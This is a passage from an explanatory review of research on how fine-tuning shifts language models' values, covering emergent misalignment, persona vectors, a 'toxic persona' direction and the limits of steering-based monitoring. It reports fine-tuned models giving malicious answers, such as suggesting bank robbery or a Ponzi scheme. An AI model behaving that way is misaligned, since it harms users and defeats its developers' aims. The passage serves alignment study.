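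Most of the evidence about entanglement in existing models concerns knowledge. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) measures how far a model's ability to use a fact in one task, such as answering an open question, is entangled with its ability to use the same fact in another, such as checking a statement. The scores differ between tasks, so entanglement comes in degrees. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which different training procedures made models more or less entangled while the data and the method of removing knowledge stayed fixed. Removing some knowledge did more damage to the rest in the more entangled models. The paper acknowledges that the different training procedures may also have changed other properties of the models.

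If values are entangled in the same way, a developer who trains a model on tax law may unintentionally weaken its honesty. The damage may also be hard to undo. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) argues that once training has changed shared weights, only a saved copy of the model can restore the earlier behavior exactly.

But a model can behave badly after fine-tuning even if training hasn't destroyed anything. Chindemi and Grewe cite a 2024 study in which fine-tuning seemed to remove some of a model's abilities, but translating the prompts into another language partly restored them. The abilities were still there, but the model had stopped using them. This is like closing the gate in the gated version of the test network. A developer should therefore look for prompts that bring an honesty value back before concluding that fine-tuning has removed it.

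### Large updates, small updates and bad advice

The size of an update can be a misleading measure of how much a model's values have changed. If we treat the test network's six weights as a point in space, Change 2 moves the point by 0.8, Change 4 by 1.13 and Change 3 by 1.43. Change 3 moves it the furthest but leaves every score the same.

In the best-known case of a narrow update with broad effects, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws. Afterward, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result known as *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this didn't happen when the code was secure or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational.

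Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge whether the answers showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Good advice in the same fields didn't have this effect, and since each set of advice contained 6,000 examples, the difference came from the content of the examples.

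Wang and colleagues cite a study by Turner and others that reproduced emergent misalignment with an even smaller intervention, a *rank-1 adapter* on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter multiplies a column of numbers by a row of numbers and adds the result to the matrix. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training sets only 10,000 numbers, but they can change all 25 million entries. Reinforcement learning, as we saw, changes few entries, but its update has nearly full rank. Which update is larger depends on whether we count entries or independent directions, and we couldn't tell from either count that one of the models had become malicious.

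Training that could change every weight sometimes has little effect on the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. At each stage, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. They had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and they defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance. A value in this sense is narrower than honesty, which would have to affect choices across many topics.

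Supervised fine-tuning changed these averages quickly. Training one Llama model on real conversations with a chatbot raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on synthetic instructions instead hardly raised the probability of a neutral answer, but raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15. In each case, the model moved toward the stance most common in its training data.

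Preference optimization usually did less. Bhatia and colleagues explain this by the data, because the better and worse answers in standard collections mostly differ in style and express similar values. They therefore made a new collection in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The table gives the change in support for immigration under three methods, when the new data favored support:

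| Method | Standard data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

Only DPO fits the explanation. Its effect was much larger when the answers expressed opposite values, but the effects of PPO and SimPO were no larger than before. The runs may have started from different models, which would make the columns harder to compare. Still, the method seems to matter as much as the data. PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, and SimPO stops training the model to favor the better answer once that answer is sufficiently more likely than the worse one. Preference optimization on standard data had little effect overall, but SimPO did raise support for climate action by 0.27.

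At the other extreme, a tiny change can destroy far more than a value. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single weight could leave a language model unable to produce sensible text. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment that replaced a model's weights with predictions from a statistical formula. The predictions were close for most parts of the network. Replacing one layer raised the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 16%. Replacing nine or more layers raised it from about 23 to over 100,000, because small errors grew as they passed from layer to layer. A model this damaged loses its honesty value only as part of a general loss of function.

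### Directions that survive training

Some updates may leave a particular state in place while changing the weights around it. To check whether a state has survived, researchers need a way to recognize it. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Like Han and colleagues' value vectors, each is the difference between two average activations. One average comes from answers given under instructions that bring out the trait, and the other from answers given under instructions that suppress it. Researchers keep only the coherent answers that follow the instructions.

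Once developers have a persona vector for a trait, they can *steer* a model by adding the vector to its activations to strengthen the trait, or subtracting it to weaken the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how they can also use these vectors to monitor a model's traits and to counteract unwanted changes after fine-tuning.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted such vectors for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humor at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion weights. A usable vector appeared after as little as 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early vectors to the activations of the finished chat model still strengthened the traits, although the model had since gone through the rest of pretraining and three further stages of training.

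They conclude that the same direction persists through training. However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of about 73 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so the early and late vectors are clearly related. But a push along the early vector moves the activations only 0.3 times as far along the late one, and the rest of the push is perpendicular to it. The steering effect might come entirely from the part they share, which would also explain why vectors from later stages generally worked better.

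The trait itself also changed during pretraining. Examples of harming people for pleasure became more common among the "evil" texts that the researchers used to calculate the vectors. Later, preference optimization weakened the steering effect of the vectors for evil and sycophancy, while supervised fine-tuning weakened only the one for rudeness. In a second model, Apertus-8B, vectors for evil from before a late stage of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version. Most of these traits survive a great deal of training if "the same state" means a direction that roughly keeps its effect, but few do if the direction, its strength and its meaning must all stay the same.

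### A persona that fine-tuning turns up

Wang and colleagues used directions of this kind to explain emergent misalignment. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents each activation pattern as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They compared how active each direction was in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, then steered along each of the 1,000 directions whose activity had increased most to see whether it affected misalignment.

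Ten directions had a strong effect, and Wang and colleagues call the most effective one the "toxic persona". The texts that activate it most are usually toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones. Wang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others as further evidence that a few directions can account for such broad changes in behavior.

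Their explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. Bad advice is easier to produce in the voice of such a character, so fine-tuning on bad advice makes the character more active, along with its other habits. In the test network, this would be more like opening a gate than giving a unit new weights. It would also explain why 35 short training steps on secure code were enough to bring a misaligned model's score down to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked almost as well, but a model retrained on it was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code. Training on health advice may have closed the gate without undoing what the model had learned about writing insecure code.

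Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened directions related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened others related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Steering along single directions made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misaligned answers. The result is therefore less likely to depend on something peculiar to GPT-4o.

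The toxic persona doesn't explain everything that changes. Steering GPT-4o along the toxic persona direction made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make its factual answers less accurate, whereas steering it along a direction related to sarcasm did reduce accuracy. "Misalignment" therefore names several states that fine-tuning often strengthens together, and the same could be true of "the honesty value".

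A direction's activity can also change before a model's choices do. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on good and bad examples mixed in different proportions. The toxic persona direction became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. A developer who tested only the model's answers would have missed the change at 5%.

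### Reading, steering and choosing

In experiments like these, it is easy to confuse three findings: that we can still read a trait from a direction, that steering along the direction still has the same effect, and that the model still makes the same choices. The test network shows how they come apart. The first column gives what v mainly responds to, and the second gives the effect of adding 1 to v's activation:

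| | v responds mainly to | Adding 1 to v changes the score by | Honest option A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | honesty | +2 | A wins |
| Change 2 | honesty | +2 | B wins |
| Change 4 | benefit | +2 | B wins |
| v's outgoing weight set to 0 | honesty | 0 | B wins |
| v and u exchange all their weights | benefit | +1 | A wins |

Change 4 matters most here because steering can't detect it. Unit v no longer responds mainly to honesty, but steering along it has exactly the same effect as before, since steering tests only what a state does to the rest of the network, not what normally produces it. When an old persona vector still works on a newer model, this shows only that its effects on the rest of the network have survived. To test whether its causes have survived too, researchers would have to check whether the same situations activate the direction before and after training. Interchange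 interventions would also help, since they use only activations that real inputs produce.

Each method relies on a different assumption about when a state stays the same. Comparing the angles between vectors treats states as the same if their vectors are similar. Wang and colleagues compared activity along the same dictionary of directions before and after fine-tuning, which assumes that each direction keeps its meaning. They considered this reasonable because their fine-tuning was brief, and noted that longer training might require other tools. Bhatia and colleagues looked only at answers, so by their measure two models with the same average stances have the same values, whatever produces those stances.

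Researchers also choose which directions to look for. They derived the vectors for evil and sycophancy from written descriptions of each trait, and a different description can give a different vector. *VSPO* (2026) notes that the effects of steering can depend heavily on how researchers construct the vector, which layer they use and how strongly they apply it, and that one vector may affect several traits at once. Failing to find a direction also doesn't prove that the model lacks it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a trait vector that the usual method couldn't extract from a model, but which researchers recovered by transferring one from a related fine-tuned version. The paper leaves open whether a map of a model's traits would remain accurate after fine-tuning.

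The tests are small. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured steering on 20 prompts, with ten answers to each, and Wang and colleagues used 44 questions for their main score. Twenty prompts are enough to detect a large average effect, but they may not include the situations in which a value would fail.

An average can also hide a lot of variation. In one comparison, steering toward evil raised a model's evil score by an average of 11.2 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26.5. The average would be the same if one answer in nine went from completely harmless to completely evil and the rest didn't change. With expressed values, changes can cancel out completely. Bhatia and colleagues asked 50 questions on each topic. If fine-tuning turned ten answers from support to opposition and ten others from opposition to support, the average would stay the same even though the model's position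 had reversed on 40% of the questions. If the same happened on a test of honesty, the ten new lies might all be in cases where lying is advantageous, and the ten new truthful answers in cases where nothing is at stake.
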